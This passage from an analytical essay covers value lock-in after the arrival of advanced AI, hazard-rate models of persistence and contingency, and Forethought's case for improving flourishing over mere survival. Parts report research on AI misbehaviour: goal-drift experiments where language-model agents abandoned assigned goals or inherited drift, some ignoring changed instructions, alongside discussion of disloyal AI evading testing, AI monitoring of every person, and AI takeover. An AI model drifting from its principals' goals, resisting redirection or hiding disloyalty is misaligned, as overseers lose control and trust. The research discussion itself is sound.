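- have copies with less exposure to a problem supervise those that work on it for a long time
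- start up several original copies to judge a hard case, and give each the evidence in a different order
- take a majority vote to remove random drift

Voting among eleven copies of an AI is no safer than relying on one if they all drift for the same reason, such as an argument that persuades every copy. The institution could keep its systems away from that argument, or in the extreme case stop all philosophical and technological progress. Testing could also miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it meets an input the testers were unable to produce. Tools that let supervisors read an AI's internal computations might catch such a system, but nobody knows how well they would work on future systems.

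All this assumes that developers can give AI the intended goals. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would find this easier, because it could use slow and expensive methods and ban competing systems. They expect misaligned AI to rule the world if developers fail, so failure would probably not bring back ordinary human politics.

### How well today's AI agents hold their goals

Recent experiments bear on this argument's assumption that AI systems can keep a goal while they accumulate experience. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage investments in a simulated stock market. Each model received a goal, such as low carbon emissions, and then read news and emails that favoured a competing one. On a drift scale from 0 to 1, models with a plainly worded instruction to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, though a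 more forceful instruction reduced drift considerably.

In a harder test, the models had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to the main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of just 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell those it already held. Filling the temporary phase with meaningless text caused little drift, but filling it with examples of the agent giving nonsensical replies caused more. Arike and colleagues therefore suspect that agents imitate the behaviour in their own history, though they call this evidence only suggestive.

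Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models, which barely drifted in 30 steps. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Many continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. In one version, most models recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

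A long-lived institution would have to pass records from one AI system to the next, so later systems could inherit drift from earlier ones. A freshly reset copy would avoid this only if it could judge a case without reading much of the record. Menon and colleagues also changed the instructions partway through some runs, and two models kept following the old goal. An earlier record can therefore lead an agent astray and also make it hard to redirect.

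Neither experiment can give an estimate of r2. The models got their goals from written instructions rather than training, the simulations were short, and developers have since released more capable systems. The samples are also far too small. An agent that failed in 1 per cent of runs would still have about a 9 per cent chance of completing 240 runs without failing, and a lock-in lasting a million years would need a far lower failure rate.

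### Defending the institution

Finnveden and colleagues next consider an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Loyal AI systems would do all its essential work, so nobody could bring it down by refusing to cooperate. To stop active threats, it could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 for a year of constant use. If prices fell a hundredfold, as they could within a few decades if past trends continued, watching one person for a year would cost about $880.

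The institution might only need to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, becoming a serious military rival or leaving for space without permission. The main uncertainty is cybersecurity, because a single attack could do more damage in a highly centralised world.

Natural disasters seem less threatening. Ord's estimate of natural existential risk works out to about one in a million per year. Asteroids and large volcanic eruptions endanger humanity mainly because their dust blocks sunlight for years, and an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power in the meantime.

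Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less certain that AI systems can be given stable goals, although they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but can't show that they have ruled out every source of drift.

They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could avoid drift by not changing at all. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

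If an institution's chance of ending is the same every year, that chance must be about one in ten million for the institution to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, and about 7 × 10^−13 for an even chance of lasting a trillion. These calculated rates describe what a determined institution might achieve. The donor still has to estimate the chance that someone builds such an institution and that it protects existing paint laws.

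### Lock-in without a master plan

Forethought describes several other ways in which r2 could fall. A dictator might live on as an AI and fill the army, police and government with copies of himself. Parents or rulers might choose the next generation's values, and a regime whose citizens were designed to support it would need little surveillance. People might also alter their own minds, for instance to make a religious belief immune to evidence.

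A world with several powers could also be stable if defending territory became much easier than conquering it. Forethought thinks star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. A lasting balance of power would be better for the paint donor than a world government with a single building code.

Some arithmetic shows how far lock-in escape velocity, in which each period of secure power secures a longer one, could carry a regime. Suppose a government has a 5 per cent chance of losing power in each period, and that the periods last 10 years, then 20, then 40 and so on. It has a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and a 42 per cent chance of surviving seventeen, or 1.3 million years. If every period lasted only ten years, its chance of surviving even 1,000 years would be 0.6 per cent. The result depends on the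 periods doubling in length while the risk in each stays the same. (The 5 per cent is an illustration.)

Finnveden and colleagues also expect stability to build up gradually. A group could secure its position for a few decades, learn to build more reliable AI, and only later decide which values to make permanent. They add that if AI speeds up research and politics, wars and shifts of power that used to take decades could happen within a few years, so leaders might need an unusually stable order just to stay safe during their own lifetimes. If leaders failed to create one, the same acceleration would raise r2, so the rate could rise sharply before it falls.

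### Competition and changing minds

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson criticises the lock-in argument in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change. Software doesn't die either, yet it "consistently rots". He thinks the argument needs a power that somehow keeps its values stable and then takes over the world. The only scenario he finds remotely adequate is a single AI rapidly becoming more capable than all of humanity, which he doubts will happen.

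*AGI and Lock-in*, published a year later, describes precautions that partly answer his objection. Cities and firms change because new people join and existing members learn, whereas an institution could keep restarting the same AI system. But Finnveden and colleagues assume a dominant power without showing how it would arise, so this part of the objection remains. Forethought replies that once AI starts improving itself, capability would grow so fast that even a small lead could become decisive.

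Hanson and Karnofsky had already debated whether competition would keep the world changing. Karnofsky agrees that military rivalry could outlast the other sources of change, since advanced societies could still attack one another, but he suggests that attacks might become too risky or costly, as with nuclear deterrence. Even if rivalry continued, its result might be predictable. In the future Hanson envisages, the population grows until almost everyone has to work constantly to survive. That would be a single attractor, and the effect of the paint grant would disappear on the way to it.

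Other critics say that designing new beings and altering one's own mind would cause instability, because both resemble a faster form of evolution. They argue that groups with fixed values would lose to groups that kept adapting, and that immortal leaders would have to keep up with new technology to stay in power. This objection is strong when rivals are closely matched. But if one coalition already controls most of the world's AI, Finnveden and colleagues think no technology would favour particular values enough for a weak group to overtake it. An AI could also adopt new methods without giving up its goal, which is harder for people because their values often limit the methods they will accept.

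### What remains in r2

Even a successful lock-in could end or stop mattering for several reasons, which affect r2 in different ways.

| Source of change | Effect on the difference an action made | How the rate changes over time |
|---|---|---|
| Alien civilisations | Conquest could impose the same rules whatever existed before | Almost zero at first, higher after a billion years or more |
| End of usable resources | Ends all value, so it works as a cut-off date | No yearly rate until very late |
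| Universe-wide physical events | Could destroy everything at once | Unknown, probably very low |
| Drift through learning | Changes the goals of the AI systems that enforce the rules | Falls if testing improves |
| Voluntary change of mind | Repeal or adoption by those in charge | Depends on what the rules allow |
| Philosophical convergence | Different societies adopt the same policy after reflection | Higher with more reflection |
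| Rivalry between powers | Conquest or imitation spreads one side's rules | High until one side wins or defence becomes easy |
| Loss of cohesion over distance | Distant settlements drift apart, so the effect survives in part | Rises as a civilisation expands |

Some of these events would affect both the world with the action and the world without it. If aliens have a one-in-a-billion chance each year of conquering Earth and imposing their own paint rules, this adds one in a billion to r2. If instead the AI guardians of a ban have a one-in-a-billion chance each year of drifting into repealing it, and the guardians of a code without a ban have the same chance of drifting into adopting one, the two rates add up to two in a billion.

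Finnveden and colleagues consider aliens the most likely source of disruption to an otherwise secure lock-in. They cite a model in which first contact is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions favourable to alien life. Hanson expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will leave only a few dozen of the nearest galaxies within reach, so a civilisation that controlled those would never meet outsiders again.

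Physical events are harder to assess. Standard cosmology predicts no sudden universe-wide disruption, but scientists have studied the universe for only a few hundred years. The universe has gone 13 billion years without such an event, but this is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if one had happened.

A voluntary change of mind could undo a lock-in much sooner. Finnveden and colleagues think that perhaps almost nobody would build a very stable institution around a goal they couldn't later revise. Under a permanent democracy, for example, r2 for the paint ban could stay at 2 per cent.

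Philosophical convergence, in which moral reflection leads every society to the same goal, would remove differences in values even if no institutions failed. Finnveden and colleagues write that only societies that refused to investigate some questions could then preserve different values.

Distance need not cause drift if every group of settlers starts with the same stored goals and an agreed way to resolve disagreements. But settlements in different galaxies couldn't consult one another in time to correct a mistake. A civilisation that only wanted to survive the death of the Sun could stay within a few neighbouring star systems, where messages would take a few years.

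### Putting a number on the rate

A simple model applies the average duration under a constant hazard to a locked-in state. If k is the average chance per year that the state ends, and only complete years count, then

expected duration = (1/k) − 1 years

The original proposal for this calculation divides k into ending by catastrophe and ending by choice. More intelligent AI should be better at preventing catastrophes, but it might also be more willing to end a state by choice, for example if the state was only a means to another goal and a better means appeared. Humans might similarly give up factory farming because a new technology replaced it. So a very capable AI would not necessarily have a very low k.

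The writer guesses, with roughly 50 per cent confidence, that k lies between 10^−12 and 10^−5. This gives an expected duration of between about 100,000 years and a trillion years.

Neither end of the range has much support. The writer calls the lower figure "somewhat of a wild guess", based on the idea that AI might prevent catastrophes far better than people do. The upper figure comes from the 99.999 per cent reliability that engineers aim for in telephone and electrical systems. That figure measures the share of time a system works, not the yearly chance that it stops working for good, and the writer admits that the two aren't comparable. The writer also thinks k could be much higher than 10^−5 because the lock-in might be ended by choice.

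The width of the range matters as much as its position. Suppose k certainly lies within it and every power of ten is equally likely. The middle value, about 3 × 10^−9, implies a duration of roughly 320 million years, but the average duration is about 62 billion years because the lowest rates contribute most of it. A donor who used that average would rely almost entirely on the wild guess at the lower end.

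k is not the same as r2, either, since a state that never protected paint laws could outlast the effect of a ban. The effect could also outlast the state, if whoever took over kept the old code.

The writer expects k to start relatively high, while the AI is weak and has competitors, and to fall once the AI controls the Earth and spreads into space. The early years can then affect the expected duration as much as the final rate does. If k is 0.1 per cent a year for the first 1,000 years and 10^−8 a year afterwards, the state has a 37 per cent chance of surviving the early period and an expected duration of about 37 million years. If the early period lasts 10,000 years instead, the chance of surviving it falls to about one in 22,000 and the expected duration to about 5,500 years.

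## Significance, persistence and contingency of values at the AI transition

People who help to bring about a lock-in have achieved little, however long the lock-in lasts, if the world would have settled into the same state without them. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) distinguish this question of contingency from significance, which is how much a change matters at a given time, and persistence, which is how long it lasts. MacAskill applies all three concepts to historical events in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). They also help to judge whether the moral values people hold when AI arrives will affect what happens afterwards.

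### The three factors

The framework compares the world after some event, such as a successful campaign, with the world as it would otherwise have been. T is the total time for which some feature of the world is present after the event, and V is the total value the feature contributes. ΔT and ΔV are the differences the event makes to T and V.

- Significance is ΔV/ΔT, the average value per year of the extra time.
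- Persistence is T.
- Contingency is ΔT/T, the share of the feature's duration that is due to the event.

The product of the three is ΔV, the total difference in value.

One of the book's examples is the extinction of the glyptodonts, giant armoured mammals that humans probably hunted to extinction about 12,000 years ago. Their absence is very persistent, since it may last until the end of the universe. MacAskill guesses that it is not very contingent, because other hunters would probably have killed the last ones later. If that had happened 500 years later, the original hunters are responsible for 500 of the 12,000 years of absence so far, a contingency of about 4 per cent. Over the next million years the contingency falls to 0.05 per cent, but the hunters' effect is still 500 years without glyptodonts. The novel *Jane Eyre*, by contrast, is highly contingent, because nobody else would have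 written exactly that book.

MacAskill and colleagues also give an example in which timing matters. A feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. Without the event it would be present only in the second and third periods, and with the event it is present in all four. Persistence is 4, contingency is one half, and significance is 4.5 (the average of 1 and 8), so the event adds 9 units. If the event had added only the first period, it would have added 1 unit, and if it had added only the last, 8, although persistence and contingency would have been the same. In a civilisation that grows after AI arrives, a norm that would have appeared a little later anyway matters even less than its contingency alone would imply, because the extra years come while the civilisation is still small.

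### The same factors as yearly rates

The framework can be translated into the hazard rates used for the lead-paint ban. If a country repeals its ban at a yearly rate a, and would adopt one by itself at a yearly rate b, then

persistence = 1/a, contingency = a/(a + b), and their product = 1/(a + b)

Persistence multiplied by contingency gives the average lifetime of the difference in Tarsney's model. In the earlier example, with repeal at 1 per cent a year and adoption at 5 per cent, the ban lasts 100 years on average and its contingency is one sixth, so the campaign accounts for about 17 of those years.

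This translation doesn't quite match the published definitions, because it counts only the years until the first repeal, whereas MacAskill and colleagues count all the time the feature is present, including any later return. Over 1,000 years, the country would have a ban for 836 years on average after a successful campaign and for 819 without one. By the published definitions, persistence is therefore 836 years and contingency only 2 per cent. Their product is still about 17 years. Two people who agree on the facts can therefore report very different contingencies for the same campaign.

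The published definitions also need a final date. MacAskill assumes in the end notes to *What We Owe The Future* that the universe ends, because some states would otherwise persist forever. Without an end date, the country would have a ban for an infinite total time with or without the campaign. The 17-year difference would remain, but the ratio would not reflect it.

Significance corresponds to what Tarsney calls importance. Neither version includes the chance that a campaign succeeds, so a donor still has to multiply the result by the number of percentage points the grant adds to that chance.

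### Abolition and the effect of a delay

MacAskill's main example of a contingent moral change is the abolition of slavery. He thinks it more likely than not that, if history were rerun a hundred times, at least 1 per cent of the world's people would still be enslaved once technology reached today's level in ten to ninety of the reruns.

Part of his case is that abolition went against Britain's economic interests. British consumers paid 48 per cent more for sugar in the first four years after emancipation than in the last four years of slavery, and the government paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation. The historian Christopher Brown called the British antislavery movement a "historical accident", although he later withdrew the word "accident" because the movement had many causes. Another historian, Michael Taylor, thinks emancipation in 1833 depended on the collapse of the Tory party,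 pressure from antislavery societies and violent resistance by enslaved people, and could otherwise have come decades later.

David Eltis, by contrast, argues that the spread of liberal ideas in north-western Europe made abolition very likely, because a belief in equal rights is hard to reconcile with slavery. MacAskill replies that societies tolerate such inconsistencies for a long time. For example, people are outraged when someone abuses a dog, yet billions of animals suffer in factory farms every year.

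Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) criticises the book for crediting moral campaigners while leaving out Toussaint Louverture, John Brown and Abraham Lincoln. The book's notes do cite historians who say that the Haitian revolution and later Caribbean rebellions strengthened the British movement, but the book treats revolts mainly as causes of moral change. If abolition depended on who won wars and revolts, its contingency is only partly a question of whether people would have come to oppose slavery anyway.

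A moral norm might last for centuries, so a delay of a few decades in adopting it may mean only low contingency in the ordinary sense. An AI transition could make the delay permanent if it fixes each country's laws as they stand. With the rates above and an arrival hazard of 10 per cent a year, a country that has a ban today has a 94 per cent chance of having one when AI arrives, against 31 per cent for a country without one. The campaign therefore accounts for two thirds of the 94 per cent, whereas in a world without AI it accounts for one sixth of the ban's duration. The share is larger because a country without a ban has less time to catch up.

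### How much the values matter, and for how long

Today people with very different moral views want many of the same things. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, attributes this partly to the usefulness of health, wealth and freedom for almost any goal. People who think only pleasure matters and people who think only satisfied preferences matter can both support a vaccine. With much more advanced technology, they could each pursue their own ideal directly, and a life designed for maximum pleasure might contain few preferences. A difference in values that hardly matters now could then have a large effect every year.

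The differences already matter for animals, since farmers slaughter more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year. A norm about farm animals could lose its value if animal farming disappears, but a norm about digital minds could become more important, because people might create them in large numbers and design them to accept bad treatment without complaint.

Values could last far longer than they do now if AI systems enforce them. In 2022 MacAskill put the chance that some set of values eventually becomes locked in, if civilisation survives long enough, at more than 80 per cent, and the chance that this happens this century at more than 10 per cent. He stressed that these estimates were very uncertain.

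He is surprisingly cautious about persistence without AI. An earlier draft of the book described research claiming that the harms of slavery lasted for centuries. After critics attacked the field's methods, he commissioned a review of some of its main papers and then left the claims out.

Forethought gives another reason why values might change less after AI. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances as older generations die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works similarly, people who can choose their successors' values would remove one of its main causes.

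### Would the same values have prevailed anyway?

The most optimistic view is that people with superintelligent advisers would correct their mistakes and come to agree on values. Much moral disagreement comes from factual disagreements, which AI could help settle. Some readers of drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a world dictator would probably work out what is good and do it. If so, the values people hold when AI arrives would have very low contingency.

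Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that moral reflection will lead people to the same values. They compare reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but could be far apart after a hundred miles. Today's agreement may exist because nobody has reflected for very long. People may also ask their AI advisers only how to achieve what they already want, much as politicians choose advisers who share their views.

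Their argument covers each main theory of morality. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, everyone might discover them, but they might be so strange that people would refuse to act on them or avoid learning them. If no such truths exist, people have no common answer to find. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters might disagree about which experiences are most pleasant and what kind of mind should have them.

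Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly ask whether people will converge on the correct values, but contingency depends only on whether they will converge at all. If every society ended up with the same mistaken norm, the values held at the transition would make no lasting difference. Their warning that humanity may converge on the wrong view therefore doesn't show that present values matter. Their walking comparison does, because it suggests that people would end up with different values.

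Past moral change is ambiguous. Many countries have come to accept democracy and reject slavery, which looks like convergence. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer three other explanations:

- One wave of liberal values happened to spread, and a different one might have spread if China had industrialised first.
- Liberal values help industrial economies to grow.
- Trade and the fear of war push countries to conform.

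The first explanation implies that today's values are highly contingent. The other two imply that similar values would have appeared anyway, though for reasons that might stop applying once human labour has no economic value.

*Competition* could also make values converge, if societies or people with some values outgrow the rest. People who care about the distant future may save more, so their share of the world's wealth should rise. However, patience is compatible with almost any goal, and this shift may be too slow to matter if someone locks in the important decisions soon after AI arrives. Competition can also leave several stable outcomes. MacAskill cites a study in which 34 per cent of Indians but only 3.6 per cent of Brazilians were vegetarian, and he expects the gap to have deep historical roots. The data are from the 1990s, though, and other estimates differ. Even if competition allows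 only one stable outcome, reaching it may take so long that a norm adopted early still makes a large difference. In that case, b would be low but above zero.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main reason for hope is trade. Most people might care little about digital minds, but if treating those minds well costs them little, the few who care could pay them to do it. AI could help by making contracts that nobody can break. The protection might then exist whether or not the original rules included it, which would make the norm less contingent.

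This depends on the minority having something to trade, the majority not banning the deal, and threats being unprofitable. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless those who do care hand over resources. A society that cares more about animals is a better target for such threats, and if suffering weighs more than happiness, the harm from carrying out a few of them could outweigh the benefits of trade. Trade also works less well between groups that both want as many resources as possible for different purposes.

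A participant in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a 2026 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, described one dispute where a bargain might be possible. Some people think that a great future must have recognisably human values, while others want successors that are radically different from us. Both groups want to prevent an AI catastrophe but could disagree deeply about what should happen if one is avoided.

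With trade, the majority's beliefs matter less and it matters more who has power. Suppose that one person in a hundred would bargain to protect digital minds. If 1,000 people chosen at random held all the power, the group would almost certainly include at least one such person. With only ten people, the chance would be about 10 per cent, and with a single dictator it would be 1 per cent. People who reach such positions are also not a random sample. Forethought expects would-be dictators to be more sadistic and narcissistic than average, and points out that a dictator need never hear an opposing argument.

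There is another reason to expect slow convergence on animals and digital minds. Enslaved people, women and workers won rights partly by protesting, striking and rebelling. Animals can't organise, and digital minds might be designed never to complain. Norms that protect them have to rely on others' concern for them, so b could be lower than the history of human rights suggests. This argument is weaker if protection becomes very cheap, since slight concern might then be enough.

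### A norm for AI systems

Suppose that governments write a common set of rules for all AI systems in 2036, and that a campaign raises by one percentage point the chance that the rules protect animals and digital minds. Once in the rules, the protection has a one-in-a-million chance of being removed each year, and each year with it is worth 100 units more than a year without it. The table shows how the result depends on how quickly others would add the protection if the first version left it out. All the figures are illustrative.

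| | Others soon add it | As hard to add as to remove | Others almost never add it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that others add it | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| Persistence | 1 million years | 1 million years | 1 million years |
| Contingency | 0.01% | 50% | 91% |
| Average lifetime of the difference | 100 years | 500,000 years | 909,000 years |
| Value of the campaign | 100 units | 500,000 units | 909,000 units |

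The protection is equally secure in all three columns, but the campaign's value differs about 9,000-fold between them. The middle column is a natural assumption if AI enforces whatever the rules contain, because that enforcement would prevent additions as well as removals. The first column requires rules that are easy to improve but very hard to weaken. Some constitutions are designed this way, but whoever wrote the rules would need to decide in advance what counts as an improvement.

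Agreement can also come before the rules are written. If governments were already 90 per cent likely to include the protection, a campaign could add at most ten percentage points. That cuts the campaign's maximum value tenfold, a far smaller reduction than if others would add the protection within a century. An advocate who expects moral reflection to bring agreement therefore needs to know whether it would do so before or after the rules become hard to change.

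Uncertainty about which column is right strengthens the advocate's case. Someone who assigns a 90 per cent probability to the first column and 10 per cent to the last should expect the difference to last about 91,000 years. Confidence in convergence would have to reach about 99.99 per cent to reduce the expected duration to a few hundred years. But the calculation assumes that somebody will enforce the rules for a million years. If the yearly chance of removal were also 1 in 100, all three columns would give a difference of 50 to 100 years.

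### Where the framework can mislead

Persistence and contingency are not independent, because both depend on the loss rate a. Making a norm harder to remove raises its persistence but lowers its contingency. For example, cutting the paint ban's repeal rate a hundredfold raises persistence a hundredfold but lowers contingency from 17 per cent to 0.2 per cent, so the difference the ban makes lasts barely longer.

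As with τ and r2, multiplying averages misleads when the factors are uncertain. Suppose a norm is equally likely to prove popular or controversial. If it is popular, it lasts a million years, but others would have adopted it within a century anyway. If it is controversial, it lasts a century, and its contingency is 99 per cent because others would hardly ever have adopted it. In both cases, introducing the norm makes a difference for about 100 years, yet multiplying average persistence by average contingency gives about 250,000 years. What We Owe The Future says in a note that this problem will not be hugely important for the book's purposes. It could be important at the AI transition, where persistence might vary by a factor of 10,000.

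MacAskill and colleagues avoid the error by defining the factors from expected totals, so that contingency is the change in expected duration divided by the expected duration. In this example that gives about 0.02 per cent, which is not the average of the two contingencies. Because the correct figure is hard to guess, in practice a donor would have to average the differences directly, and the three factors would then add little.

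As with Tarsney's S, the answer depends on how one describes the feature. The exact wording of a rule about digital minds is as contingent as the text of *Jane Eyre*, since no other drafters would have written the same sentences. But other drafters might have written a rule that worked nearly as well. If their rule would have provided 95 units of protection a year and the actual rule provides 100, the significance of the exact wording is 5 units a year. An advocate who combined the wording's contingency with the full 100 units would overstate the rule's value twentyfold.

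Finally, some changes make a norm better without making it last longer. Suppose a campaign doubles the number of inspectors who check how companies treat digital minds but does not change how long the rule stays in force. Significance is then undefined, because its formula divides by ΔT, which is zero. MacAskill and colleagues offer a second version in which significance is the feature's average value over its whole duration, V/T, and contingency is ΔV/V, the share of its total value that is due to the event. In the four-period example, this gives a significance of 3.75, a persistence of 4 and a contingency of 0.6, and the product is again 9. This version works for the inspector example, but its contingency is harder to estimate because it has to include every way the event changes the feature's value.

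## Changing which stable state is reached, or improving the one that is

Doubling the number of inspectors improves a rule that would have been in force anyway, while the lock-in argument mostly concerns actions that make a good stable state more likely than a bad one. The same formula covers both kinds of action.

### Changed probabilities and changed values

Suppose that the world settles into one of several stable states after the AI transition. Each state has a probability, P, and a value, V, which covers everything that happens for as long as the state lasts. The expected value of the future is the sum over all the states:

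EV = P1 × V1 + P2 × V2 + P3 × V3 + …

An action can alter the probabilities, the values or both. To find its effect, calculate the following for each state and add up the results:

(new P − old P) × old V + new P × (new V − old V)

The first term is the gain from changed probabilities and the second is the gain from changed values. Here is an invented example with three states.

| State | Probability | Value | Contribution |
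|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Global dictatorship | 0.3 | 20 | 6 |
| Shared government | 0.5 | 60 | 30 |
| Whole future | 1.0 | | 36 |

A campaign against dictatorship moves two percentage points of probability from dictatorship to shared government, for a gain of 0.02 × (60 − 20) = 0.8 units. Another campaign wins better treatment for digital minds under shared government, which raises that state's value from 60 to 62. At the original probability of 0.5, the gain is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. Together the campaigns gain 1.84, which is 0.04 more than the sum of their separate gains, because the better treatment now applies to a state with a probability of 0.52. The formula includes the extra 0.04 in the gain from changed values, though it depends on both campaigns.

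The value of preventing a takeover also depends on what happens instead. Cutting the chance of takeover by two percentage points is worth 1.2 units if those worlds end up with shared government, but only 0.4 if they end up as dictatorships. If a dictatorship had a value of −20, replacing a takeover with one would do harm.

### The case for concentrating on catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, which says that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He thinks the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad.

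Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) calls this assumption Dichotomy and defines it more exactly as the claim that nearly all the probability is on futures whose value is close to either zero or some high value, and that nothing we do can move the world into the range between.

If Dichotomy is true, Maxipok is close to right. Suppose that every good future is worth between 95 and 100 units, every bad one is worth between 0 and 5, and a good one is 80 per cent likely. Improving the good futures adds at most 0.8 × 5 = 4 units of expected value, while removing the 20 per cent risk of a bad one adds at least 0.2 × 90 = 18.

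Forethought considers three reasons to believe in Dichotomy and rejects them all. The first is Bostrom's own suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. One version of this argument is that people soon run out of things to buy for themselves, so very rich people would spend nearly everything on their moral goals, even if they cared about those goals only a little. Forethought replies that some selfish wants never run out, such as the wish to live as long as possible. The moral goals might also be mistaken. For example, people could spend the resources of whole galaxies on temples to a favourite god.

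Another reason is that value may have an upper limit. If a hundred billion very happy people lived in peace on a restored Earth, hardly anyone would accept a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better, which suggests that such a world is already close to the limit. It is hard to believe that badness also has a limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Roughly 10^22 star systems are within reach. If goodness reaches its limit at one happy solar system and badness has no limit, even a minuscule chance of a universe full of suffering would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, which would be an argument against Maxipok.

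The alternative, on which value keeps growing with the number of happy people, also has problems. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written online debate, MacAskill imagined a choice between a guaranteed utopia and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a utopia 20 times the size and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. The gamble is better if value is simply added up. He finds that hard to accept, and says he isn't excited about any positive view.

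The last reason is that the best use of resources might be over a thousand times better than other likely uses, so a future not devoted to the best use would be nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence on this is slight, and Forethought is agnostic. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly.

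### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if the best use of resources is vastly better than the rest, different groups may control different parts of space. If one group puts its share of the resources to the best use and the others produce almost nothing of value, the future will achieve roughly that share of the maximum possible value. That could be 3 per cent or 60 per cent, and giving the group one more percentage point of the resources would raise the value by about one percentage point of the maximum.

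A reader objected that a division among a vast number of groups would bring Dichotomy back, since their differences would average out and nobody could shift the average. Suppose 1,000 groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of choosing the best use. The total will almost always be between 7 and 13 per cent of the maximum, and persuading one group adds at most 0.1 percentage points. But a change before the division that raised every group's chance from 10 to 11 per cent would add one percentage point. So the objection counts against late, local work more than against early work on widely shared values.

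Forethought also argues that someone who gives Dichotomy a 50 per cent chance should act partly on the chance that it is false. If a reform adds 2 units when values vary continuously and nothing when they don't, its expected value is 1 unit. This argument would fail if futures were far better on the hypotheses that imply Dichotomy, because they would then dominate the average. Forethought replies that the same reasoning would favour ever more extreme hypotheses, on which the best use is a hundred thousand or ten billion times better than the others, until there was no finite expected value.

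Some readers defended a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most things that could permanently make the future worse might make it more than ten times worse, and so would count as existential catastrophes. Maxipok would then work as a rule of thumb despite exceptions. Forethought's arguments are weaker against this version, because they mostly show that intermediate futures are possible and give less evidence about how common they are.

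### Survival against flourishing

The *Better Futures* essays, which Forethought published in 2025, quantify the dispute. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying two factors, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the chance of avoiding a future with almost no value. Flourishing is the value of the future if we do avoid that, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future.

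MacAskill illustrates this with an 80 per cent chance of Surviving and a Flourishing value of 10 per cent, figures close to his own views. Expected value is then 8 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

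The ratio of 36 is the product of two simpler ratios:

(Surviving ÷ risk of not surviving) × (shortfall in Flourishing ÷ Flourishing)

With his figures, this is (0.8/0.2) × (0.9/0.1) = 4 × 9. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) sets out the model in more detail and gives other cases.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Size of the Flourishing problem compared with Surviving |
|---|---|---|
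| 65% | 50% | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |

These ratios compare solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. With Surviving at 80 per cent and Flourishing at 10 per cent, a gain of one percentage point in Flourishing is worth eight times a gain of one point in Surviving. How much a donation can move either number is a separate question. Forethought guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving and that work on it is 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel. Its best guess for the ratio of scale is around 100, which would leave Flourishing far ahead, but it claims only that the two are at least roughly comparable. MacAskill says tractability is the main reason he isn't confident that Flourishing comes first.

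Forethought adds that preventing a catastrophe may be worth less than the average value of the future suggests. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with 19 per cent Flourishing and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with 1 per cent Flourishing and a 38 per cent risk. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the world is 95 per cent likely to be the badly run one. The future they saved therefore has an expected Flourishing of 1.9 per cent, compared with an average of 10 per cent across the two worlds.

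### What the critics answered

MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the post that launched the series, drew replies from critics. Seth Herd, who works on making AI safe, argued that we are far from the ceiling on survival because the people who study AI alignment longest tend to be the most pessimistic. Others disputed that pattern. But the calculation is less sensitive to the risk than this exchange implies. With a 20 per cent chance of Surviving and 10 per cent Flourishing, the Flourishing problem is still 2.25 times as large as the Surviving problem. The two are equally large only when the percentages are equal. In the symposium, Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put the risk of extinction from AI at about 90 per cent, which would make the two problems about equal if Flourishing were 10 per cent.

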